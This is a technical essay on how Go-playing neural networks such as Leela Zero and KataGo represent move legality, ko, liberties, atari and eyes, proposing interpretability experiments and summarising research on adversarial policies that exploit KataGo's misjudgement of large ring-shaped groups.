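The following position fills the lower left corner of a full-size board. White's nine stones along the bottom form one chain with two liberties, a1 and i1.

```
    a b c d e f g h i
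 5  . . . . . . . . .
 4  . O . . . . . . .
 3  X X O . . . . . .
 2  O O X X X X X X .
 1  . O O O O O O O .
```

This board and the same board with a black stone added at i1 form a minimal pair. The added stone, eight points away from a1, switches which player can legally play at a1.

| Move | i1 is empty | Black has a stone at i1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black at a1 | Illegal: the stone captures nothing and has no liberties | Legal: it captures nine stones |
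| White at a1 | Legal: the chain keeps its liberty at i1 | Self-capture of ten stones |

The two black stones at a3 and b3 are in atari, and extending to a4 would still leave them with only one liberty. With an extra black stone at i1, Black can rescue them by capturing at a1, so a strong network should give that move a high probability. On a control board, the extra stone is at i2 instead and White keeps both liberties, so the probability of Black playing a1 should stay near zero.

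Distance limits how early the network can get this right, because information from i1 cannot reach a1 before the fourth residual block. If the chain ran along the whole edge of the board, with its last outside liberty in the opposite corner, the information could not arrive before the ninth. A researcher could lengthen the chain one stone at a time and record the first block at which the activations at a1 distinguish the two boards. If that block fell further behind the earliest possible one as the chain grew, the network would probably be using something slower than a direct signal across the board.

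The pair tests whether the network distinguishes a capture from a useless move, but it doesn't isolate legality. When i1 is empty, Black's move at a1 is illegal and would be useless even if it were legal. White's move at a1 on the same board is legal but terrible, since it fills one of the chain's two liberties. The network should give both moves almost no probability, so its output alone doesn't show whether it registers that the rules forbid only one of them.

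### Does Leela Zero allow self-capture?

It is also unclear whether Leela Zero's rules allow White's move in the lower right cell of the table. Du wrote that the rules forbid a move on a point without liberties unless it captures something. David Wu, KataGo's author, replied that Leela Zero trained under Tromp–Taylor rules, under which only single-stone self-capture is illegal.

The Leela Zero FAQ appears to support Wu, since it states that the program uses Tromp–Taylor rules. But the statement answers a question about wrong scores, and explains why the program doesn't remove dead stones before counting. The University of Alberta course notes also point out that programmers use the name "Tromp–Taylor" loosely, often for a version that forbids self-capture. In the Go forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, the user jaca listed the no-suicide rule as one of the very few pieces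 of Go knowledge in Leela Zero, which fits Du's account. But a user's remark in a discussion of strategy carries little weight against Wu, the author of a leading Go program.

These statements don't settle the question, which depends on the function that Leela Zero's search used in self-play to decide which moves to consider. A researcher should check that function before labelling any data. One practical way is to give the program a position in which one move would capture two of the player's own stones, and list the moves its search allows. The trained network's policy is a poor guide because it would give such a move almost no probability under either rule.

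Until somebody settles the matter, experiments can use single-stone self-captures, which are illegal on both accounts. These have only enemy stones around them, however, so they never require the network to check whether one of the player's own chains has a second liberty.

Even the ban on single-stone self-capture depends on which form of superko applies. Situational superko, which also compares whose turn it is, permits the move because the other player moves next. In a program that combined this form with legal self-capture, the move would be another way to pass.

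KataGo offers a cleaner way to study multi-stone self-capture because it trained under rules that allow it and rules that forbid it. By default, half of its self-play games allow such moves, as Wu confirms in the forum thread *More questions about supporting Daoqi in KataGo* (2022). A researcher can create a minimal pair by keeping every stone in place and changing only the input that specifies the rule. The experiment needs positions where self-capture is worthwhile, and these are rare. One example is a self-capture that forces a reply during a ko fight, after which the player can retake the ko. If KataGo's policy gives the move a high probability under one rule and a low probability under the other, the difference must come from the rule, and patching can trace it from the input onwards.

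### How earlier positions reveal a ko

The ko rule makes a move's legality depend on the game's history as well as the current position. Suppose Black has just played at h3 and captured a single white stone at g3. Every neighbour of g3 must now be black, since the white stone had no liberties left. White can legally play there again only if the move captures something, and it could capture only the chain containing h3. Any other black chain next to g3 had a liberty elsewhere while White's stone was there, and it still has that liberty.

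If the chain at h3 has another liberty, White's return to g3 is a single-stone self-capture. If h3 is a lone stone with no other liberty, the ko rule forbids the move because it would restore the previous board. But if h3 has joined other black stones and the whole chain is in atari, the move is legal because White captures at least two stones, which produces a new position.

The diagrams show the last two cases just before Black plays at h3. Column i is the right-hand edge of the board.

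```
    Retaking is forbidden      Retaking is legal
      e f g h i                  e f g h i
   5  . . . . .               5  . . . . .
   4  . . X O .               4  . . X O O
   3  . X O . O               3  . X O . X
   2  . . X O .               2  . . X O O
   1  . . . . .               1  . . . . .
```

Leela Zero's input planes contain enough information to distinguish them. The plane for White's stones one turn ago contains g3 and the current one doesn't, while the planes for Black's stones show that h3 is new. In the left-hand diagram, every point that matters is within the 3×3 patch around g3 except i3, which is two points away. The first convolution covers the patch and the first residual block reaches beyond i3, so distance wouldn't prevent the network from completing the test in that block.

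A network might also learn a shortcut during training, which is to avoid any point where it has just lost a single stone. This shortcut would be right in the first two cases and wrong only in the third, which is much rarer than an ordinary ko. Du found that Leela Zero's policy is very good at avoiding simple ko recaptures and noted that its reliance on the history planes is easy to confirm, but she left open how the network uses them. Both the full test and the shortcut would handle ordinary kos well, so the right-hand diagram is a better test. If the network tends to avoid capturing the two stones there, it is probably using the shortcut.

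A convolution also has no built-in symmetry under rotation. Black's capturing stone can be above, below, left or right of the point White wants to retake, and the network may have learned a separate detector for each direction. A claim about the mechanism therefore has to cover all four directions.

### Repetitions that eight positions cannot show

Superko also bans longer cycles, but the input limits which ones the network can detect. The input contains only the current position and the seven before it, so a move that completes a cycle of more than eight moves recreates a position outside the input.

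| Repetition | Moves in the cycle | Do the eight positions show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stone self-capture | 1 | Yes |
| Ordinary ko | 2 | Yes |
| Three kos, taken in rotation | 6 | Yes |
| Four kos, taken in rotation | 8 | Yes, in the oldest position |
| Five kos, taken in rotation | 10 | No |

Each ko has to change hands twice before the board repeats, which gives the numbers for several kos. A stone played elsewhere can't be part of such a cycle unless it is later captured, because it would leave the board changed. A pass can be part of the cycle, but it uses up one of the eight places in the history.

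Beyond eight moves, the input doesn't determine the correct answer. Two games can have the same last eight positions but different earlier ones, so that a move is legal in one and illegal in the other. The network must give the same output in both, whatever its weights are. We can't learn anything about its algorithm from these errors, so such cases don't belong in a test set.

Cycles that fit into the history are still much harder to detect than an ordinary ko, because superko requires comparing whole boards, while ko requires only a local comparison. For example, three kos may be in different parts of the board, with one player about to complete the cycle. To recognise the repetition, the network has to determine that the current board differs from the one five moves earlier only at the two points that this capture would change. One extra stone anywhere on the board would make the move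 legal.

There is also little reward for learning superko. In over a thousand games between programs on the online Go server KGS, *Superko in KGS Computer Go Tournaments* counted ten that ended because of the rule, which effectively decided the result in four of them. Leela Zero's network may well have learned nothing about long cycles, leaving the search code to handle them.

### Signs of legality in the policy head

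The existing evidence about legality inside Leela Zero comes from Du's work on the policy head, which is simple enough to analyse through its weights. Du found that the head's last layer mostly copies the two numbers it receives for each point into the score of the corresponding move. The step before it computes those numbers from the 256 channels, so researchers can read from its weights which channels raise or lower a move's score.

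Channel 166 makes the largest positive contribution to one of the two numbers. At the end of the network, its activations look much like the final policy. Du found a resemblance in earlier layers too, as far back as layer 0, the first residual block, where the channel is active only at unoccupied points. Channel 24 contributes most to the other number, and its activations look similar but are shifted down by one row. Du reports that the channels with negative weights are those that indicate illegal moves.

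So the network separates occupied points from empty ones almost at once. That isn't surprising, since the input contains a plane for each player's current stones and a single convolution can compute

$$\text{empty} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{own} - \text{opponent}).$$

More interestingly, the result is already in a channel that the policy head uses 39 blocks later. The network seems to start with a map of available points and gradually turn it into a map of good moves.

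The negative channels may represent illegal moves in general, or they may mark little more than occupied points. On an ordinary board, nearly every illegal point is occupied, so the two kinds of channel would look almost the same. They should differ on surrounded empty points. In the corner position with i1 empty, a channel for illegal moves should be active at a1 when Black is to move and inactive when White is, while a channel for occupied points would be inactive in both cases.

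It is also unclear how much the negative channels matter. If channel 166 is inactive at an occupied point, that point already lacks its main source of support and may need no further suppression. A researcher could replace the negative channels in the last block with their average values and see whether any illegal moves gain probability. Forbidden ko recaptures are the most likely to gain, because every part of the network that doesn't use the move history can strongly support them.

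In AlphaGo Zero's policy head, which Leela Zero copies, a ReLU follows the step that produces the two numbers and turns negative values into zeros. If an occupied point gets a strongly negative value and a poor move gets a slightly negative one, both become zero, and their final scores then depend mainly on the last layer's constant terms. This step may erase any distinction the network makes between illegal and merely bad moves, so it makes sense to look for that distinction before the ReLU.

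No published study appears to have traced a full circuit for identifying legal moves in a Go network, covering occupied points, self-capture and ko. Researchers have made more progress on legal moves in Othello, where they have often studied small networks.

### Separating forbidden moves from bad ones

The training data barely distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. In a search of 1,600 simulations, most go to a few promising moves, and many other legal moves may never be visited. Their training target is then exactly zero, the same as for illegal moves. The only difference comes from randomness in self-play. The Leela Zero FAQ describes 3,200 simulations per move, with noise added to vary the moves, so a bad legal move occasionally gets a visit. One visit in 3,200 raises its target to about 0.03%, while an illegal move's target stays at zero.

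A probe for legality can easily learn to detect unattractive moves instead. If it is trained on the activations at surrounded points, with labels from the exact test, and does very well, it may have found a direction that means "nobody would want to play here". Comparing illegal points with legal points of equally low probability, such as a player's own small eyes, removes part of the problem. But a player's own eyes differ from the opponent's in obvious ways unrelated to legality, and the probe could use those differences too.

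Forbidden ko recaptures avoid this difficulty because an illegal recapture can be what would otherwise be the best move. Changing the history planes can also change the move's legality while the stones on the current board stay the same. For example, suppose Black is to move and can take a ko at h3. The players can make the same three moves, at h3 and at two points elsewhere, x and y, in two different orders.

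| Turn | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Plays at y | Takes the ko at h3 |
| White | Plays at x | Plays at x |
| Black | Takes the ko at h3 | Plays at y |
| White's retake at g3 is now | Forbidden | Legal |

The two orders end with the same board and the same player to move. They differ only in the two positions between the starting board and the final one, and each of these differs at the points g3, h3 and y. Leela Zero's input consists of 6,498 zeros and ones, and six of them differ between the two orders.

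The ko should be large enough that White's retake is clearly the best move when it is legal, for example because a big group depends on it. A researcher would keep only positions where the network gives the retake a high probability after order 2. After order 1, that probability should fall almost to zero. The difference between the two log probabilities is the effect to explain, and the researcher can report patching results on the same zero-to-one scale that Du used for ladders.

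The first patches would change the input itself. Of the six numbers that differ, the four at g3 and h3 record the capture and the other two record when Black played at y. If copying the first four from order 1 into order 2 suppresses the retake and copying the other two does not, the network is responding to the capture. Such a patch creates an impossible history, in which two black stones appear on the same turn, so the result needs support from complete sequences that could occur in a game. Patching activations block by block around g3 would then show where the network combines the old positions with the current one, and which channels carry the result to the policy head.

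A channel that suppresses retaking the ko might represent that the move is illegal or only that it is a poor one. To tell these apart, the researcher needs a second set of positions in which the ko is worth very little and a much bigger move is available elsewhere.

| Value of the ko | Black has just taken it | Two moves have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Forbidden, probability near zero | Legal, high probability |
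| Trivial | Forbidden, probability near zero | Legal, probability near zero |

In the bottom row, the policy output is nearly the same in both columns, so a channel that tracks the move's quality should have about the same value in both. A channel that represents legality should differ between the columns in both rows. The researcher could select candidate channels using only the decisive kos, then test whether they also distinguish legal from illegal moves in the trivial ones.

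Changing the move order introduces a confound, because the fight around g3 is more recent in order 1. Strong players often answer the latest move nearby, and the network may treat recent captures differently for reasons unrelated to the ko rule. The legal recapture of two stones in the right-hand diagram above provides a control, since the same two orders of play work there and White may retake after both. A channel that reacts the same way to that recapture as to a true ko represents a recent loss at that point, which would be the shortcut again.

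If a channel passes these tests, the researcher can copy its value from a forbidden recapture to a good legal one. The network should then stop choosing the legal recapture. The researcher could also check the same channel in the corner position, with Black to move and i1 empty, where the rules forbid a1 for a different reason. If the channel is active there too, the network has something like a general category of illegal moves. There is little reason to expect this, because training rewards the network for avoiding forbidden ko recaptures that would otherwise be attractive, but hardly at all for distinguishing a useless self-capture from any other useless move.

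## Counting liberties and escaping atari

To test for self-capture, a network has to know which chains are in atari, which means counting their liberties. A program does this in two steps. It starts from any stone of the chain, adds every neighbouring stone of the same colour, and repeats this from each added stone until it finds no more. Programmers call this a *flood fill*. Then it collects the empty points next to those stones. Landman defines a liberty as an empty point next to "one or more" stones of the chain, so a point that touches two of them still counts once. The liberties of a chain $C$ are therefore a set,

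$$L(C) = \{\,p : p \text{ is empty and touches at least one stone of } C\,\},$$

and the liberty count is the size of the set, $|L(C)|$.

The simpler method of adding up each stone's empty neighbours gives the wrong liberty count even for three stones in an L shape.

```
    a b c d e
 5  . . . . .
 4  . . X . .
 3  . . X X .
 2  . . . . .
 1  . . . . .
```

The stone at c4 has three empty neighbours (b4, c5 and d4), the stone at c3 has two (b3 and c2) and the stone at d3 has three (d2, d4 and e3). The sum is eight, but it includes d4 twice, so the chain has only seven liberties. Three stones in a straight line also give a sum of eight, but they have eight liberties because no empty point is counted twice.

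### What a network could do by adding

Go programmers call the sum the number of *pseudo-liberties*. A liberty touches between one and four of the chain's stones, so the sum is between one and four times the true count. It is zero exactly when the chain has no liberties, so programs can reliably use it to test for captures. Drake (2009) described on the Computer-Go mailing list how his program used it to save time. A chain with more than four pseudo-liberties can't be in atari, so the program searched for liberties only around chains with four or fewer, and stopped when it found a second one.

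On the same list, a programmer named Isaac described a method that detects atari from sums alone. Give every point of the board a different number, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the numbers of a chain's pseudo-liberties, including repeats. The program stores $n$, the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares. A chain that has any liberties is in atari exactly when

$$n \sum_i x_i^2 = \Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2,$$

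because the left side is larger whenever two of the numbers differ. If d4 were the only liberty of the bent chain and had the number $x$, both sides would be $4x^2$. A code invented by John Tromp, which Álvaro explained on the list, also identifies the last liberty. The code uses base-5 numbers with a fixed number of ones and zeros elsewhere, so a sum such as 03030 can only come from adding 01010 three times.

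So a network could recognise atari from a few totals, without keeping a list of liberties, but it would still have to gather those totals from the whole chain. It could instead pass the largest and smallest numbers among the chain's liberties from stone to stone. The two are equal exactly when the chain has one liberty. A ReLU can compute a maximum, since $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and counting a point twice doesn't change a maximum.

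These methods would produce different errors. A network that added up empty neighbours would miss an atari when the last liberty lay inside a bend, because it would count that point twice. A network that passed on maxima would do equally well on bent and straight chains. Bends are so common that training has probably removed the error for small chains, but it may remain in large ones.

Some double counting is also hard to correct locally. In the diagram, the stone at c3 joins the two stones that touch d4, so a small patch of the board is enough to correct the sum. But two stones can touch an empty point from opposite sides and be connected only by a long path of stones. A network has to trace that path to determine whether they form one chain and share the liberty, or belong to separate chains.

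### Where networks miscount

Leela Zero's mistakes seem to occur mostly with large chains. In his reply to Du's study, Wu pointed to issue 877 in the project's public bug tracker, which records positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or that certain moves would put it there. He concluded that the network had learned layers of heuristics that nearly always work, rather than a correct general algorithm.

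In a forum discussion, Wu wrote that networks have no trouble with small groups, only with large ones that often sprawl like a sea urchin. He also reported that giving a network the liberty counts as inputs made its blind spots for shortages of liberties disappear entirely, as far as he could tell. This is an experienced developer's impression, not a measured error rate, but it suggests that the mistakes come from miscounting liberties rather than from lacking a concept of atari. Wu gave KataGo such inputs, for counts of up to three, but it still misjudges large ring-shaped groups. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a report on KataGo's training, lists large-scale fights and unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern programs.

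Leela Zero seems to have learned gradually to count small chains. In the discussion *Missing Mates* (2018), a user called jkiliani recalled that the program used to put its own groups into atari "all the time". The networks form a numbered series, so a researcher could run the same atari positions on early and late ones to see which chain lengths each handles correctly. Individual anecdotes are less useful. In the position that opened jaca's forum thread on the suicide rule, network 203 appeared to overlook the danger of filling its own liberty, even with 10,000 playouts. That could be a counting error, but jaca suggested that the program, which put its chance of winning as high as 90%, had detected the danger but gave it no weight because it was winning anyway.

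Minimal pairs give better evidence. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) built 1,000 of them to test LoGos, a language model that recommends and explains Go moves. They took professional games and changed where one earlier stone was played, so that a particular move gave atari in one version but left the opponent's chain an extra liberty in the other. The model labelled the move correctly in both versions in only 14.6% of pairs, and labelled it as atari both times in 58.1%. When the move did give atari to a single chain, the model recognised it in 69.8% of cases with two-stone chains and 58.0% of cases with chains of five or more stones.

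LoGos processes text and has a very different architecture from Leela Zero, so these error rates are weak evidence about convolutional networks. The method for building pairs would work for both, because it changes a move in the game record and keeps the rest, which produces the full legal history that Leela Zero needs for its input planes. Chen and colleagues also used KataGo's evaluations to select pairs in which losing the atari made the move much worse, so a competent network should respond differently to the two boards.

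### Wu's experiments with distant stones

Before KataGo, Wu experimented with smaller networks that learned to predict human moves. One test position contained a group that had just lost an eye at its lower end and could live by making another elsewhere. An ordinary network found the right move when the two places were fairly close together, but missed it when they were far apart.

Wu then added a block with *chain pooling*, which gives every stone the largest value in its chain. This carries information from one end of a chain to the other in a single step. The network then found the move at any distance as long as the stones were solidly connected, and it improved somewhat even when there was a gap in the chain. It also did better in large capturing races, where two groups each try to capture the other first, and in endgames where filling one of a large chain's liberties required a defence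 far away.

The improvement didn't carry over to play in general. With one pooling block of 32 channels, the prediction loss was 0.010 nats worse, and the gap persisted through 64 million training steps. (The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms.) The new network won 292 of 600 games against the old one. Between equally strong players, chance typically shifts the total by about 12 wins, so this result shows no clear difference in strength. Two pooling blocks with 64 channels each improved the loss by about 0.005 nats after 10 million steps, but Wu expected some of that gain to disappear with more training. He also estimated that chain pooling took several times as much computation as an ordinary convolution.

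He had more success with *dilated convolutions*. These also combine nine values, but take them from points two or three apart, so each step carries information further but loses some local detail. Wu changed 64 of the 192 channels in the first convolution of every block after the first. A five-block network then solved the same kinds of position, including one that required answering a distant liberty-filling move in a capturing race. The loss got neither better nor worse, and at first the extra computation seemed small.

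Wu later tested dilation in 14-block networks trained on games by Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The network with dilated convolutions scored 19 to 25 Elo points higher than two networks without them. But two networks he had trained identically had once differed by 34 points, so the gain may be due to chance. He also found that dilated convolutions ran noticeably slower on graphics cards, and concluded that they offered little to networks already deep enough to carry information across the board.

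These experiments show that limited reach causes errors in shallow networks. In Wu's five-block networks, information could travel only about 15 points. Leela Zero's 40 blocks allow 81 steps, so distance alone can't explain why it misses an atari on a large chain that fits well within that range. Wu suspected that deep networks use distant information less than their number of layers would allow, and cited research suggesting the same.

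They also suggest why training leaves the errors in place. Suppose, for illustration, that one position in a thousand depends on a distant liberty, and that solving it raises the probability of the right move from 1% to 50%. The loss in that position falls by 3.9 nats, but the average over all positions falls by only 0.004, less than half of what Wu's first pooling block lost elsewhere. Wu chose the test positions by hand and didn't measure how often such positions occur, so the true figure is unknown.

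### From one liberty to three

For the escaping-atari task, Du suggested using only cases where playing at the chain's last liberty increases its liberties from one to three. If the move leaves the chain with two, the opponent can give atari again and start a ladder, whose outcome may depend on a distant stone. With three, the opponent can't give atari on the next turn, so no ladder starts immediately.

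In the diagram, the lower left corner of a full-size board, Black is to move and the five black stones are in atari.

```
    a b c d e f g h i j
 5  . . . . . . . . . .
 4  . . O O O O O . . .
 3  . O X X X X X . . .
 2  . . O O O O O . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . . .
```

If Black plays at h3, the chain gets three new liberties, at h2, h4 and i3. The network can compute this from the points around h3. To detect that the move is urgent, it also needs information about the white stone at b3, six points away, which leaves the chain with no liberty except h3. Moving that stone to a harmless point elsewhere gives the second board of a minimal pair, in which the chain has liberties at both ends and Black can safely wait.

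Information from b3 can't reach h3 before the third residual block. Lengthening the chain, as in the self-capture test, would show at what length the difference in the network's output disappears. The test also needs bent chains, because in a straight chain the path along the stones is the same as the shortest path across the board. In a U-shaped chain with white stones filling the gap, the two ends can be close together while the path along the stones is long. The researcher could overwrite the activations at only the bottom of the U with values from the other board. If this changed the probability of the escaping move, at least part of the signal would be travelling along the chain.

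The researcher should exclude positions where a white chain next to the black stones is in atari, since Black could also escape by capturing it. Three liberties don't guarantee safety, because White may be able to surround the black chain from a distance without giving atari. The researcher should therefore use a search to check that extending saves the stones, and that saving them is worth more than playing elsewhere.

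Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh, participants in a Redwood research programme, did a preliminary investigation of this behaviour. Du mentions their investigation but gives no measurements or mechanism from it, so the task is still open.

### Literal liberties and fighting liberties

Wu doubted that a strong network literally counts liberties. He expected it to track something closer to what experts call *fighting liberties*, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. Sometimes the opponent has to make a preparatory move before filling a liberty. The manual of GNU Go, an older open-source program, has an example at the edge of the board, shown here with an extra white stone at e4.

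```
    a b c d e f g h
 4  . . . . O . . .
 3  . O O O O O O .
 2  O O X X X X X O
 1  . . O . X . X O
```

The black chain has two liberties, d1 and f1. White can't start at f1, which is an eye. If White plays d1 first, the stones at c1 and d1 have only one liberty, b1, and Black can capture them there. White therefore has to connect at b1, then play d1, then capture at f1, so the chain has three fighting liberties although it has only two literal ones.

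Wu added that a single number may not be enough. A group could have four fighting liberties in a race against one opposing group and six against another, because some preparatory moves matter only in one of the fights. If a ko is involved, the count may not be a whole number. A probe trained to predict the literal count could then do fairly well just because that count usually correlates with the number of fighting liberties.

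Small changes to the diagram can distinguish them. If White already has a stone at b1, the preparatory move is unnecessary. If the white stone at e3 is missing, the black chain has one more ordinary liberty, but the stone at e4 prevents Black from escaping there.

| b1 | e3 | Literal liberties | Fighting liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White stone | White stone | 2 | 2 |
| Empty | White stone | 2 | 3 |
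| White stone | Empty | 3 | 3 |
| Empty | Empty | 3 | 4 |

A channel that tracks literal liberties should respond to e3 but not b1, while one that tracks fighting liberties should respond to both and have about the same value on the two boards where White needs three moves. To test whether the network uses the channel, a researcher could set up a capturing race that the black chain wins with three fighting liberties and loses with two. If it does, copying the channel's values from one board to the other should change which moves the network prioritizes.

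The experiment needs many versions of the position, which could be produced with a method from a study of the board game Hex, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). Lovering, Forde and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept by moving a small pattern around an empty board. Their counterexamples had the same number of pieces, but the pieces that formed the pattern were scattered. They also compared each probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a random control task. In Go, the pattern above would have to stay on an edge, but it could slide along all four edges and be mirrored.

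The probe should also treat liberty counts as separate categories. Barratt and Pan gave their network a separate plane for each number of liberties because some differences between the numbers matter more than others. A network that learns its own representation may likewise distinguish sharply between one, two and three liberties but group all larger numbers together. A linear probe for the exact number would then do poorly even though the network had the liberty information it needed to play.

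Wu's objection is much weaker for chains in atari. A chain with one literal liberty can normally be captured in one move, so the two counts agree except when ko forbids the capture. The counts can differ when a chain has two liberties. This is another reason to study the difference between one liberty and more than one before looking for a general counter.

### The case for starting with eyes

Wu advised studying eyes before liberties. An eye is either there or not, and a network only has to count to two. A group with two real eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, so if the network wrongly counts a second eye, it should predict with great confidence that the group will live. The effect of an extra liberty depends on the rest of the position. A group with many liberties but no eyes can still be dead if every group around it is safe, so overcounting its liberties may not change the network's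 prediction.

This is a good argument about the effect on the output, but eyes are harder to label correctly than liberties. A program can count literal liberties exactly in any position, whereas whether an unfinished eye gets completed may depend on who plays next. The high probe scores that Tomlin and colleagues reported for patterns don't show whether networks recognise real eyes. Their program labelled any connected empty region as an eye if only stones of one colour surrounded it. This rule includes false eyes and leaves out real eyes that contain a dead enemy stone. An experiment should therefore start with completed one-point eyes, where a program can check which chains touch each eye.

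Eyes and liberties are also easy to confuse, because the empty point inside a one-point eye is itself a liberty. A researcher can separate them by moving an enemy stone from an ordinary outside liberty to a point diagonal to the eye. On the edge of the board, one such stone can make the eye false. If the researcher chooses positions where every chain keeps the same number of liberties, only the status of the eye changes. The group should have one other real eye and room to make a third some distance away. Making the third eye is urgent only when the first is false, so the probability the network gives that move measures whether it distinguishes a false eye from a real one. Increasing the distance would then repeat Wu's test on a network with enough layers to carry information across the board.

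## Large cyclic groups: an error that a circuit should explain

A *cyclic group* is a group whose stones form a large closed ring, usually around some of the opponent's stones. Human players have no special trouble with such groups, but strong Go programs often judge them safe even when the opponent is about to capture them. This mistake is useful for interpretability because changing a single stone can switch it on or off, and Wu has proposed a specific mechanism for it.

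### How an adversary beat KataGo

Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played old versions of KataGo that didn't search, and moved on to stronger opponents once it was winning often enough.

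An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained again, and the new adversary learned to capture rings. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it used 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans. It lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

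The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It lost to a novice on the research team and received a beginner's rank after thousands of games on the KGS server.

In a typical game, the adversary places a small square group that looks dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds the group, and its stones eventually form a ring. The adversary surrounds the ring in turn, over the course of a hundred or more moves. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, until move 189 KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

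Before the adversary settled on rings, it exploited errors like those in the bug reports about Leela Zero. Around 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo playing without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties and surrounded by many kos and stones in atari. KataGo often lost by filling one of a group's last two liberties to connect some stones. Most of these groups weren't rings, and the method almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. So KataGo's network also misjudges large groups that aren't rings, but a moderate search usually corrects those errors. Errors about rings are much harder to correct by search. In five positions where KataGo had gone wrong, it still chose a losing move even with a billion simulations.

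### The same weakness in other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining, against two programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), although its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. Those rates are low, but a beginner would normally win no games against either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations per move. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on KGS, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

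The adversary's lower win rate against Leela Zero could mean that Leela Zero evaluates rings more accurately, or only that rings arise less often in its games. Wu entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero. All three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did. He concluded that the difference probably arose mainly because the adversary had trained specifically against KataGo.

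### How a relay would overcount on a ring

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone and suggests that it counts liberties by passing partial counts along the chain. Suppose a stone has one liberty to the north and receives a count of three from the stone to its east. It then passes a count of four to the stone to its west. A separate count travels in the opposite direction.

For a chain without branches, number the stones in order and let $a_i$ be the number of liberties that stone $i$ touches. After $n$ layers, the count arriving from one side is

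$$r_i^{(n)} = a_{i-1} + r_{i-1}^{(n-1)}, \qquad r_i^{(0)} = 0.$$

The count from the other side, $l_i^{(n)}$, follows the same rule in reverse, and the estimate at stone $i$ is $a_i + r_i^{(n)} + l_i^{(n)}$. No counts arrive from beyond the end of the chain, so both counts stop growing once they include every stone on their side. If no empty point touches two stones, every stone then has the correct total. The method also works on a branching chain if each stone adds up the counts from all the other branches and sends nothing back the way it came.

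A ring has no end where the counts can stop. The diagrams show part of a full-size board, with a closed ring on the left and an open one on the right.

```
      f g h i j k l m n         f g h i j k l m n
 14   . O O O O O O O .    14   . O O O O O O O .
 13   O X X X X X X X O    13   O O X X X X X X O
 12   O X O O . O O X O    12   O X O O . O O X O
 11   O X O O O O O X O    11   O X O O O O O X O
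 10   O X O . O . O X O    10   O X O . O . O X O
  9   O X O O O O O X O     9   O X O O O O O X O
  8   O X O O . O O X O     8   O X O O . O O X O
  7   O X X X X X X X O     7   O X X X X X X X O
  6   . O O O O O O O .     6   . O O O O O O O .
```

On the left, Black's 24 stones form a single chain with two liberties, j12 and j8. White can capture the whole ring in two moves and Black can't prevent it, because the white chain inside has two eyes, at i10 and k10. On the right, a white stone replaces the black one at g13, so the ring is open. The 23 remaining black stones are still one chain with the same two liberties. They still enclose the white chain, and Black still can't save them.

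On the right, the relay gives the correct answer, two. On the left, each count goes round the ring, collects both liberties in 24 steps, and then collects them again. In general, on a ring of $k$ stones with $m$ liberties, a count that never stops grows by about $m$ for every $k$ steps. After $n$ steps, the two counts and the stone itself have covered $2n+1$ stones, so the estimate is

$$T(n) \approx \frac{m\,(2n+1)}{k}.$$

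For the ring in the diagram, the count is 2 after 12 steps, 4 after 24 and about 13 after 80. Leela Zero has roughly 80 convolutions. These numbers only illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured such a count inside a network. A trained network might pass counts along in only some of its layers, or limit how large they can get.

Programmers can make the same mistake by writing a flood fill that doesn't record which points it has visited. Wu points out that this code is shorter and works on every chain that doesn't loop back on itself. To avoid the mistake, a network would need extra channels to record where each liberty came from, and it would have to learn to use them. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are so common and compact that a few layers can recognise them directly. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than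 0.1% of games, so the simpler method would almost always be good enough.

One of KataGo's inputs marks every chain with exactly two liberties, so the network receives the correct count for the ring in the diagram. If a relay causes KataGo's errors, it must be overcounting something else, such as larger numbers of liberties, fighting liberties or eyes. Leela Zero has no such inputs, so it could be miscounting ordinary liberties.

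### What happens when the ring is broken

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. Wu found that the error consistently disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded, as in the right-hand diagram. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or inside. Another participant in the discussion had doubted that rings could be the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo solves such problems unless they involve a large ring.

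Wang and colleagues built similar pairs of boards. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but left the best moves, the liberty counts and the life or death of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

These edits show that closing the ring causes the error, but they don't show that the network is counting. A network with no relay might make the same error because the shape was very rare in its training. Wu said he had no explicit confirmation of the mechanism. He was more than 70% confident that the account was broadly right, but allowed that some details could be wrong or that other effects could be involved.

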